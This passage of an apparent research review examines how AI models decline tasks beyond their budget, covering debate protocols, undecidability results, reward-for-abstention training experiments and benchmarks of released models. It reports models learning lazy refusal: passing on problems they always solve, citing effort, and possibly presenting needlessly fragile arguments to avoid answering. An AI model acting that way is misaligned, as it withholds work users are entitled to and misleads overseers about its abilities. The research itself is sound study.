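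Finally, the bound applies to a fixed tree of claims. Another argument for the same answer might be less sensitive, so the engineer can verify that the argument she was given exceeds the budget, but not that the model had no better one. A model could present a needlessly sensitive argument to justify passing on a question it could have answered. The engineer could counter this by rewarding a second model for finding a less sensitive argument, though a failed search would again do little to prove that none exists.

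### True claims that lose

An honest defender whose only argument rests on 50 papers out of 99 loses as soon as the challenger objects, just as a liar would. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because an argument deserves suspicion if it depends on many fuzzy judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. That is a good reason not to accept the answer, but a poor reason to give an honest model the same reward as a liar.

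The published protocol has no separate outcome for a model that says every available argument is too sensitive, but the overseer could add one. For example, she could give 1 point for winning all 147 debates, 0 for losing any of them, and 0.5 for saying this at the start. A model that knows its answer is false can expect at most 0.1 points from defending it, so it does better by taking the 0.5. A model with a true answer and a sturdy argument earns 1 by defending it, and one with a true answer but only a fragile argument earns 0.5 instead of 0. A model that does no work also earns the 0.5, as it would with any fixed reward for declining to answer.

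### When a few checks do harm

These theorems assume that every check gives the right result and that the result decides the debate. In a small experiment with language models, neither assumption held, and judges with a few checks did worse than judges with none.

The experimenter had a model write a page-long description of each of three fictional continents, and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, debated each question three times. The debaters could read the continent's description, but the judge could not. After reading the debate, the judge could ask another model that had access to the description whether the description supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

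| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement from the honest debater, and the checking model had rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one side had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, and the checking model answered "no". In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

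The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. If the dishonest debater's true win rate were 5%, it would still lose all 39 about one time in seven, so these debates do not show that 20 checks are better than five. The increase for the smaller judge with one check could also be chance. But the larger judge's losses rose from about 6 debates out of 318 to about 28, which is less likely to be chance.

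The judges in this experiment chose what to check. In the protocols above, a challenger points to the disputed step or a calculation sets the probability of checking each claim, and a true but irrelevant statement cannot win the debate. An engineer with a budget of two checks should probably use a similar method to choose them, rather than checking the statements that stand out to her.

### Undecidable questions come in families

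A model is rarely right to decline the code review on the grounds that the question is undecidable and no budget would be enough. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, distinguishes two meanings of "undecidable". In the more common one, a family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

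A single yes-or-no question, such as whether this code change is safe, can't be undecidable in this sense. Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is a correct algorithm for it, even if nobody knows which. The payment software also runs on machines with limited memory, so in principle somebody could examine every state it can reach. There are far too many states for anyone to do this, so the question is over budget, but it is still decidable.

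In the other meaning, a single statement is undecidable if a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. Poonen explains how the two are connected. Suppose a set of axioms could settle every question in an undecidable family. A program could then list all the proofs one by one until it found the one that answered a given question, and that program would be an algorithm for the whole family. No such algorithm exists, so the axioms must leave some of the questions open, and in fact infinitely many. For example, one could in principle write down a polynomial equation that has no whole-number solution, although the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, cannot prove this. (The example assumes that ZFC is consistent and proves only true statements about whole numbers.)

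Even a decidable family can contain a question like this. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) studies quantum particles on a square grid, where the same rules govern every pair of neighbours. The system is frustration-free if, at every grid size, some state of the whole grid minimises the energy of every pair at once. Shiraishi proves that, for particles with a given number of possible states, there is a finite grid size such that if a system has such a state at that size, it has one at every size. A method for deciding the question therefore exists.

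But Shiraishi also constructs a system that is frustration-free exactly when ZFC is consistent. Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this system is frustration-free. The two results are compatible because no algorithm can calculate the required grid size for every kind of particle. For the kind in this system, ZFC cannot prove that any particular size is large enough.

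An overseer who accepts only proofs from ZFC could never confirm the answer, whatever her budget. If she also assumes that ZFC is consistent, she can accept the answer after a short argument. The answers she can check therefore depend on her assumptions as well as her time.

### Knowing when to give up

A system can usually tell that it has not found an answer yet, but it is harder for it to know that it never will. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, study this with simple optimisation problems. In one, a patient receives two treatments that deliver a drug at rates that may differ, and a doctor wants to reach a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. If one rate is higher, the doctor should use only that treatment. If the rates are equal, any split is equally good.

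The difficulty is that a number can be described in many ways, including by a program that calculates it to any accuracy. If a question gives two rates this way, a system can run both programs and compare the results. It will eventually find a difference if there is one, but if the rates are equal it can go on comparing forever, because a difference might still appear in the next digit.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system can answer all the problems in such a collection correctly if it receives only one description of each. If it has to accept every description and always give an answer, it will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. They also show how to write a question that a given system gets wrong. The question uses the system's own code, and in MATLAB it is at most 3,300 characters longer than that code.

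These problems are solvable, unlike the halting problem, which no system can answer in every case. The errors arise because a system must recognise the problems however they are described.

A system can avoid the errors by passing. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system exists which, given a question and a time limit of M minutes, either gives a correct answer with a proof or passes by saying "I don't know". It will answer any problem with a single solution if M is large enough, but it always passes when several solutions are equally good.

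The time limit is essential. The paper defines an "I don't know" function, which is 1 for questions the system will answer at some value of M and 0 for questions it will always pass on. A program can confirm a 1 by running the system until it answers. No program can compute the function for every question in the collection, because when the system has not yet answered, the value might be 0 or M might still be too small.

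A system can truthfully report that it worked for an hour without settling a question, but it often can't know whether a second hour would have been enough. An over-budget report has the same limitation, so it should state the budget it refers to.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no randomised checker can detect the system's errors with a probability above one half on every input. This rules out only a guarantee that covers every input, so a checker could still be right 95% of the time on the questions that people actually ask. Their statement that an AI system cannot be "almost sure" therefore needs more care. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes the theorem's function from passing in practice, where a model declines when its confidence is below a threshold. Ravikumar also notes that current language models do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, and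 uses the theorem as a reason to reward passes on benchmarks, not as a proof about existing models.

### A question that the overseer can settle and the system cannot

A system may be unable to answer some questions because they are about the system itself. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider a system that may decline to answer but is never wrong when it does answer. They prove that if people assume the system is never wrong, there are always questions that those people can settle with a short proof and the system cannot.

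One version includes a time limit. Suppose a program queries the system with "Will this program stop within a trillion steps?", then stops if the answer is "no" and otherwise runs forever. If the system answered "no" with a few steps to spare, the program would stop in time, making the answer wrong. "Yes" would also be wrong, because the program would then run forever. A system that is never wrong must therefore decline to answer, unless it works for almost the full trillion steps.

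Someone who trusts that the system is never wrong can settle the question with a short argument. The program stops in time only if the system's answer is that it won't. Stopping in time would make that answer wrong, so the program does not stop in time.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties of programs, including whether a program ever enters a state its owners have defined as harmful, which is closer to what a security review checks. Retraining the system to handle one of these programs doesn't remove the problem, because someone can write a new program about the retrained system. They stress that these are worst cases and that the system could still answer a vast number of interesting questions. An ordinary change to payment software is unlikely to contain a program of this kind. If it did, the system could honestly reply "I don't know", but an over-budget report would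 be false, because the engineer could check the answer in a minute.

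## What models learn when training rewards a pass

The confidence threshold gives the best policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model can't do this at the start of training. Training reinforces whatever scored above average, so the model may settle on answering every question, or on passing on every question, before it learns which ones it is likely to get right. Several groups have trained models on questions with known answers and included rewards for passing.

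### Penalties on logic puzzles

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on puzzles about five to seven people who each either always lie or always tell the truth. The model had to work out which people were liars from what they said about one another. A correct solution earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong solution earned −λ. The researchers call this Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of the model for each of six values of λ from 0 to 20.

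With no penalty, the model almost never passed and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, it got 77.5% right, passed on 19.5%, and got about 3% wrong. With λ = 10, it got less than 1% wrong. A third of the puzzles were hard, with nested statements. The models trained with penalties from 1 to 10 passed on 60–95% of those but on only about 5–15% of the easy ones.

About 80 steps into training, the λ = 10 model was passing on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still passed on more than 95% of the hard ones. With λ = 20, the model ended up passing on everything. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that both results could depend, as in their own experiments, on whether the model becomes accurate enough for answering to once again earn more reward than passing before it stops answering. They propose testing this with their lottery control, but nobody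 has reported doing so on the puzzles.

The models' stated reasons for passing are less encouraging. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 passes and found that models cited effort in 59% of them, such as "This is taking too long," and described an impasse in their reasoning in only 14%. The reasons looked similar whether the pass avoided an error or declined a puzzle that a model with a lower penalty usually solved. In one case, the unpenalized model solved a puzzle on every attempt, while the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning until one step before the solution, then gave up, citing time and complexity.

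Some of these complaints about time may have been accurate. The model's answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and before training it hit that limit on about 90% of the hard puzzles. The penalty for an unfinished answer was one and a half times the penalty for a wrong one, so the reward also taught the model to stop before it ran out of space. The token limit applied to the model's computation, not to the overseer's checking.

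### Harder mathematics

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested each model 16 times on 2,538 problems. The last column of the table shows how often the unpenalized model solved the problems that each model passed on at least half the time.

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Passed | Right when it answered | Unpenalized model's accuracy on the passed problems |
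|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.44% | 0.1% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.05% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.23% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 75.2% |

Wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the final increase in λ, from 5 to 10, removed about 2.5 wrong answers per hundred problems and also 19 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly eight times as much harm as a right one does good.

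With λ = 1, the model passed mostly on problems that it would otherwise have got wrong. With λ = 10, the unpenalized model could solve three quarters of the problems that were passed on. Those passes made sense under the scoring rule, because a model that is 75% sure loses about 1.75 points on average by answering at that penalty. But an engineer who took each pass to mean that the model couldn't solve the problem would usually be wrong.

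The researchers used scores on the same 2,538 problems to choose which training step to report for each model, so the results probably make the models look slightly better than they are.

### Medical questions and a new format

Puzzles and mathematics mostly test reasoning, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Without a penalty, the model got 50% right. With a penalty of λ = 2, it answered 21% of the questions and got 75.5% of those right. With λ = 5, it answered 7% and got 87% of those right. With λ = 10, it passed on 99.6% of the questions.

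They then gave the trained models MedQA, a different exam whose questions describe a patient and typically run to 114 words, compared with 11 in the first exam. The λ = 2 model answered 26% of these questions and got 72.8% of those right, so its caution carried over well. The λ = 1 model did less well. It answered 76% of the new questions, up from 54% on the first exam, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.3% to 56.6%. As a result, it answered 33% of all the questions wrong, up from 22%.

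### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, and Kalai and colleagues hoped that a single model could adjust to any threshold stated in its instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model on MATH by drawing the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model passed more often when the stated penalty was higher, but its pass rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, scored slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

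Stating a penalty without training on it had even less effect. Before penalty training on medical questions, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the model's pass rate from 6.6% to 5.9%.

### Passing a question down the line

Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the separate models in a cascade. They gave each question to the λ = 10 model first, moved through the λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0 models in turn if it passed, and accepted the first answer. On the puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right with an average of 2.2 queries per question. On MATH, it got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries, close to the 91.1% from querying the unpenalized model 16 times and taking the most common answer.

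The cascade looks less impressive when compared with the individual models. The unpenalized model alone got 88.5% of the MATH problems right with one query. If the cascade stops after the λ = 1 model, it gets 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, while the λ = 1 model alone gets 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the cascade scores about 0.3 points more per hundred problems but uses about 50% more queries. A cascade does show which model answered, so an overseer could focus her checks on answers from the less cautious models.

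The researchers also gave the λ = 1 model each puzzle repeatedly, up to 64 times, until it answered. This raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5% and left almost no puzzles unanswered, but its wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. An overseer who asks again after every pass therefore gets some of the errors she trained the model to avoid.

### Grade-school mathematics

The grade-school mathematics model that passed on almost everything came from runs in which Bottman and Oblomkov varied the penalty on the GSM8K benchmark. They started each run from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had an initial accuracy of 70%. At that accuracy, answering everything and passing on everything score the same when the penalty λ is about 2.3. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value and tested it on 500 new problems.

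At penalties of about 0.6 and 1.9, the model passed on 1–3% of the problems, about the same as before training. It still answered most of the problems on which its chance of success was below the threshold. At a penalty of about 9.4, four times the break-even value, it passed on at least 99% of the problems in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

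At a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the break-even value, the model still answered 94% of problems. It needed to be right 75% of the time for answering to earn more reward than passing, and its accuracy on the training problems passed that level within 40 steps. Most of this gain was real improvement, because accuracy rose similarly at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever passed. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy also improved, to 77–80%, but the model needed 90%, and it had stopped answering by about step 80.

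Only the run at 2.9 showed some selectivity. The model passed on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the others.

### How a pass removes the learning signal

Why would a model pass on problems that it always solves? Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain this with a model that first decides whether to answer and then, if it does, writes the answer. Let a be the probability that it answers and q the probability that its answer is right. Its expected score on the question is

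a × [q − λ(1 − q)].

Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, which can be any number, instead of adjusting a directly. The push on the log-odds is

a(1 − a) × [q − λ(1 − q)].

The bracket has the right sign, so training pushes the model toward answering whenever q is above the threshold. But the factor in front shrinks as answers become rare. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. Even on a question the model would certainly get right, the push is about 250 times weaker in the second case than in the first.

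Developers commonly add a penalty, usually a KL penalty, for moving far from the original model. Che and colleagues show that the KL penalty's pull back toward answering contains the same factor a(1 − a) as the reward's push, so both fade when the model has moved furthest.

A model that learned a separate decision for each question would still answer the easy ones and pass on the hard ones. It will learn to pass on everything only if two more conditions hold: answering every training question loses points on average, and the decisions depend on something all questions share, such as a general tendency to answer. Losses on hard questions then lower that tendency for easy questions too. The average training score rises from below zero toward zero, so a developer who watches only the score will see steady improvement.

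Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, mixed so that answering everything would lose points. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. On 500 held-out questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could usually answer, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% right. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the questions that the model usually got wrong, and the median stayed at 100%, so losses on those questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones.

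Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, also stopped answering within ten steps, although it had started by answering only about half of the questions it could answer. It began to answer again about 6,000 steps later. By the end, its median probability of answering was back to 100%, but the mean was only 65%. This was a single run, and many developers would have stopped it long before the recovery.

In theory, training methods that divide each group's scores by their spread also have a fault. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, seven of them passes and one a wrong answer. After division, the wrong answer's score is about 2.6 below the average, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. If that one answer were right instead, its score would be about 2.6 above the average. When answers are this rare, the model trains as if λ were always 1, so its threshold is 50%. If an overseer chose a penalty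 of 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, training would reward answers that she wanted the model to withhold. Neither Mohamadi and colleagues nor Bottman and Oblomkov divided by the spread, so this fault does not explain their results.

### Reporting a confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to pass from training. The model answers every training question and reports its confidence in each answer. The overseer applies her threshold only when she uses the model, withholding answers whose confidence falls below it. Because the model always answers during training, the factor a(1 − a) disappears.

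One variant of RLCR gives two points for a right answer instead of one. Under standard RLCR, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right expects p² points. Going from p = 0 to p = 0.01 adds only 0.0001 points, so training does little to encourage improvement on questions the model always gets wrong. With two points, the expected reward is p + p², and the same improvement adds about 0.01 points.

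The researchers tried the two-point version on the mixture that had led the other models to stop answering. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its share of answers above the confidence threshold from 47% to about 80%. The 7B model reached 94% accuracy, with 98% of answers above the threshold. A small classifier read the confidence from the models' internal activations, and the researchers did not test whether a model would learn to state it in words.

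In a comparison on MATH, training a model directly to pass worked better than withholding answers based on stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with an RLCR-style reward and withheld its answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold for each penalty. The results were close at low penalties, but at λ = 10 the RLCR model got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained with that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. The RLCR model's confidence was coarse, since raising the threshold from 67% to 83% withheld almost no additional answers. The advantage of the RLCR method is that the same model can be used for every penalty.

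The two groups' findings are compatible. The unpenalized MATH model would have gained points by answering everything at any penalty up to 5, so the condition for collapse was probably absent. For a model that is usually right, an overseer can reward passes directly and may get better decisions. If the model would lose points by answering everything, having it report a confidence seems safer.

### A tuned reward for passing

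In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point and varying the reward for a pass instead. With no option to pass, the 2-billion-parameter Granite got 46.8% right and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen got 67.5% right.

| Reward for a pass | Confidence threshold | Granite 2B passed | Qwen 4B passed |
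|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The smaller model switched from mostly answering to mostly passing when the threshold rose above its overall accuracy. The larger model's accuracy was above all four thresholds, and its passes increased gradually. At the highest reward, its wrong answers fell from 27.3% before training to 10.3%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the smaller model's switch is far too large for that.

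On mathematics problems, Granite did not learn to pass when trained with the same reward. Before training it passed on 0.03% of them, so the reward had almost no passes to reinforce. After training it answered every problem, and its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 66%.

To get the model to start passing, Jha and colleagues first trained a copy on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After the reward training, with −0.5 points for a pass, it passed on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong. It made fewer errors than before, but it got only 57% of its attempted problems right, compared with 66% for the model that attempted everything. Random examples can teach a model to pass, but they don't show it which problems to pass on. The result was worse when they used the questions that the original model had got wrong, although this should have helped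 the model learn when to pass. About 60% of its responses were passes after this first stage, and the reward training did not correct the problem.

### Naming what is missing

A bare "I don't know" takes little effort, so an overseer might give more points for a pass that includes an explanation. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) did this for questions that lack necessary information, such as one that asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. A pass on such a question earned 0.3 points, and another 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation matched a reference description of what was missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and a pass −1.

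The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model, first on worked examples and then with this reward. It passed on 68.1% of the unanswerable test questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly named the problem in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Needless passes on answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. When they removed the penalty for needless passes, the rate rose to 36.2%.

Without the 0.7-point bonus, the model still named the problem correctly in 50.2% of cases, so most of the skill seems to have come from the worked examples and from practising on unanswerable questions. The model also improved on two benchmarks it had not trained on. The share of unanswerable questions it passed on rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other.

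An overseer could ask for a similar explanation in an over-budget report, such as which parts of the code change she would have to check and how long that would take. But she could not score it the same way, because she would have no reference description to compare it with.

### Lazy refusal by search agents

A search agent answers a question by looking up documents over several steps, so passing saves it a lot of work. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B as such an agent, giving it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they started training without worked examples and also gave 0.05 points for a pass, the agent passed on 99.9% of questions.

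Dividing by the spread may again be part of the reason. If a group contains only failures and passes, the division cancels out the size of the reward for passing, so 0.05 points push the model toward passing as strongly as 0.5 would.

Mixing unanswerable questions into training had erratic effects. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained without worked examples passed on 52.2% of the test questions, while an agent first trained on worked examples passed on only 1.8%.

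Zhang and colleagues then made the reward depend on the question. They first measured p, how often an agent trained without rewards for passing got each question right, and set the basic reward for a pass at

1 − p^γ.

The number γ, called courage, lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values make passing less attractive. With γ = 0.2, a pass earns 0.13 points on a question that the agent gets right half the time, while trying earns 0.5 on average. On a question it gets right 5% of the time, a pass earns 0.45 and trying earns 0.05 on average. Passing earns more than trying when the agent's chance of being right is below about a quarter. A second rule lowers the reward when the agent passes more often than these numbers imply and raises it when the agent passes less often.

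After initial training on worked examples, the agent given the adjusted reward (γ = 0.2) answered 52.9% of questions correctly and passed on 19.2%. An agent given a fixed reward of 0.2 points for each pass answered 48.8% correctly and passed on 23.9%. Both answered 27–28% of questions wrongly, so the adjusted reward avoided some needless passes without adding many errors. Without worked examples, the adjusted reward also prevented the collapse, and the agent passed on 24.6% of questions.

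### Selective or all-or-nothing

The table compares some of these runs. The reward column lists the points for a right answer, a pass and a wrong answer. Where two percentages appear, the first comes from the untrained model or a model trained without a reward for passing.

| Training run | Model size | Task | Reward | Wrong answers | Passes | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 4B | Competition mathematics | 1, 0, −10 | 11.4% → 2.75% | 0.1% → 34% | Not tested |
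| Mohamadi and colleagues | 1.7B | Medical exam | 1, 0, −2 | 50% → 5% | 0% → 79% | 7% wrong, 74% passes on a second exam |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | 1.5B | Grade-school mathematics | 1, 0, −9.4 | about 30% → 1% or less | 2% → 99% or more | Not tested |
| Jha and colleagues | 2B | Medical exam | 1, 0.3, −1 | 49% → 0% | 7% → 100% | Not tested |
| Jha and colleagues | 4B | Medical exam | 1, 0.3, −1 | 27% → 10% | 7% → 41% | Not tested |
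| Liang and colleagues | 3B | Answerable questions in a mixed set | 1, −1, 0 | 32% → 22% | 19% → 20% | Passes on unanswerable questions rose on two benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Search, no worked examples | 1, 0.05, 0 | 49% → 0.1% | 2% → 99.9% | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Search, after worked examples | 1, varies, 0 | 44% → 28% | 1% → 19% | Not tested |

Models learned to pass selectively when answering still earned reward often enough during training for them to keep answering. They continued to answer nearly every question when the penalty was low or when they rarely passed at the start. Models often passed on every question when the reward favoured passing before they had become accurate enough.

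Passing on everything was sometimes close to the best policy. On the medical exam, with a penalty of 10, answering beats passing only above 91% accuracy, and none of the medical models reached that even on the questions they chose to answer. But on the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered. It would also have scored well under a penalty of 20, so the model trained with that penalty gave up points by passing on everything. The grade-school model also passed on problems that it had solved eight times out of eight. An overseer who sees a model pass on everything therefore can't conclude that the questions were too hard for it.

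A collapse is also hard to predict from the average score alone. A medical model that answered everything would have lost about half a point per question at a penalty of 2, yet the model trained with that penalty learned to pick out questions it could answer. It reasoned before deciding whether to pass, whereas the trivia models had to decide with their first token. Reasoning first may have helped it recognize those questions, but nobody has tested that directly.

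In all of these experiments, the overseer knew the right answers. Liang and colleagues also knew which questions were unanswerable and why. The models could therefore learn to pass when an answer was likely to be wrong, but no reward depended on whether an answer would be hard to check. The engineer could train a model the same way on small code changes with known flaws. At best, it would learn to pass when it might misjudge a change, rather than when she could not check its verdict.

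## Whether released models admit that a task is beyond them

The models in those training experiments were small, and the researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded. Companies seldom publish the rewards used to train the models they sell, so outsiders test released models directly, usually with questions that a model should decline.

### Questions with something missing

A team at Meta built *AbstentionBench* in 2025 from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training data ends. The rest lack a necessary fact in the background or leave the user's intention unclear. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated.

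For mathematics and science, the team copied problems from three existing benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question. A word problem might become just "How much change does she get?" The test also included the original problems, so a model could not do well by declining to answer every question.

The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model passed. A small language model decided whether each reply counted as a pass, and its decisions matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Errors at that rate make comparisons between models less accurate. If they were equally common in both directions, a true gap of 20 percentage points between two models would appear as a gap of about 15.

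The 20 models tested did well at declining to answer questions with no known answer, and were almost perfect on one set of them. They struggled to decline other kinds of questions they should not have answered, and almost never did so on MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made hardly any difference, since versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined about equally often.

Training models to reason made them 24% less likely, on average, to decline to answer when they should. This average comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with similar models that had no reasoning training. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Some expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally less likely to decline unanswerable ones.

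Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a general claim about reasoning, but a separate comparison supports it. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released copies from each stage of training. The Meta team tested these and found that the last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program could mark, made the models pass less often. This is to be expected when a pass earns no more reward than a wrong answer. Adding careful instructions to the prompt made models pass more often, but the team doubted that instructions would solve the underlying problem.

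### Telling a model what an error costs

Models may answer too readily because nobody tells them that errors matter. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on 11 released models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. They used grade-school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. In the prompt, they told the model that it could pass and that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked it to maximise its expected score. A control version included no penalty.

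The models typically passed on less than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Neither figure changed much as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. In some cases accuracy fell at the higher penalties.

A model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time averages 0.8 points per question when the penalty for an error is 1 point, 0.4 when it is 5, −1.6 when it is 25, and −9.1 when it is 100. Passing on every question would score zero, so at the two highest penalties the model would do better to pass on everything, even if it had no idea which of its answers were wrong. At the two lower penalties, it has good reason to answer most questions.

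Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned a policy for deciding when to pass, and that a prompt cannot supply one. But overconfidence could produce the same results. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than about 99% confident, so a model that is 99.5% confident in every answer follows the instructions correctly by always answering. Overconfident models would need better calibration, while models that lack a policy would need practice at acting on a known level of doubt. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by also asking each model for its confidence and checking whether it answers when that confidence is below the threshold.

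The penalties were also only stated in the prompt, so models that ignored them faced no consequences. Training had rewarded the models for right answers under different rules.

### Facts that a model does not know

Newer models have much better underlying knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tracks both knowledge and guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering.

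Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and passes. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100 and a pass counts as zero. This is the penalty scheme with λ = 1, so the confidence threshold is 50%.

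The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it passed on. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and passes on 8 has a rate of 60% (12 of 20), although only 12 of its 92 answers are false.

When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced the test, only three frontier models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, respectively. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but its net score was only 20. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

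The table shows how each model's answers divided, calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate or net score. The "neither" column combines passes with partly right answers. The company revised the questions in October 2026, removing those that had become too easy, so the last two rows are not directly comparable with the others.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
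|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

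(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%.)

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On these figures, Fable 5.1 scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than about half as many points as a right answer earns. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 9, Carbon would average about 0.2 points per question and Fable 5.1 about −1.3. Either model might answer differently if its prompt stated that penalty, although stating it hardly changed how the 11 older models answered.

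Google's slightly earlier Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of all, 4%. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, partly attributes the model's gains on Artificial Analysis' overall index to this low rate. Argon ran at its highest reasoning setting, so a model trained to reason can still decline questions when it does not know the answer. This qualifies the pattern in *AbstentionBench*, at least for plain facts, but does not show how Argon would respond to a problem with a missing number.

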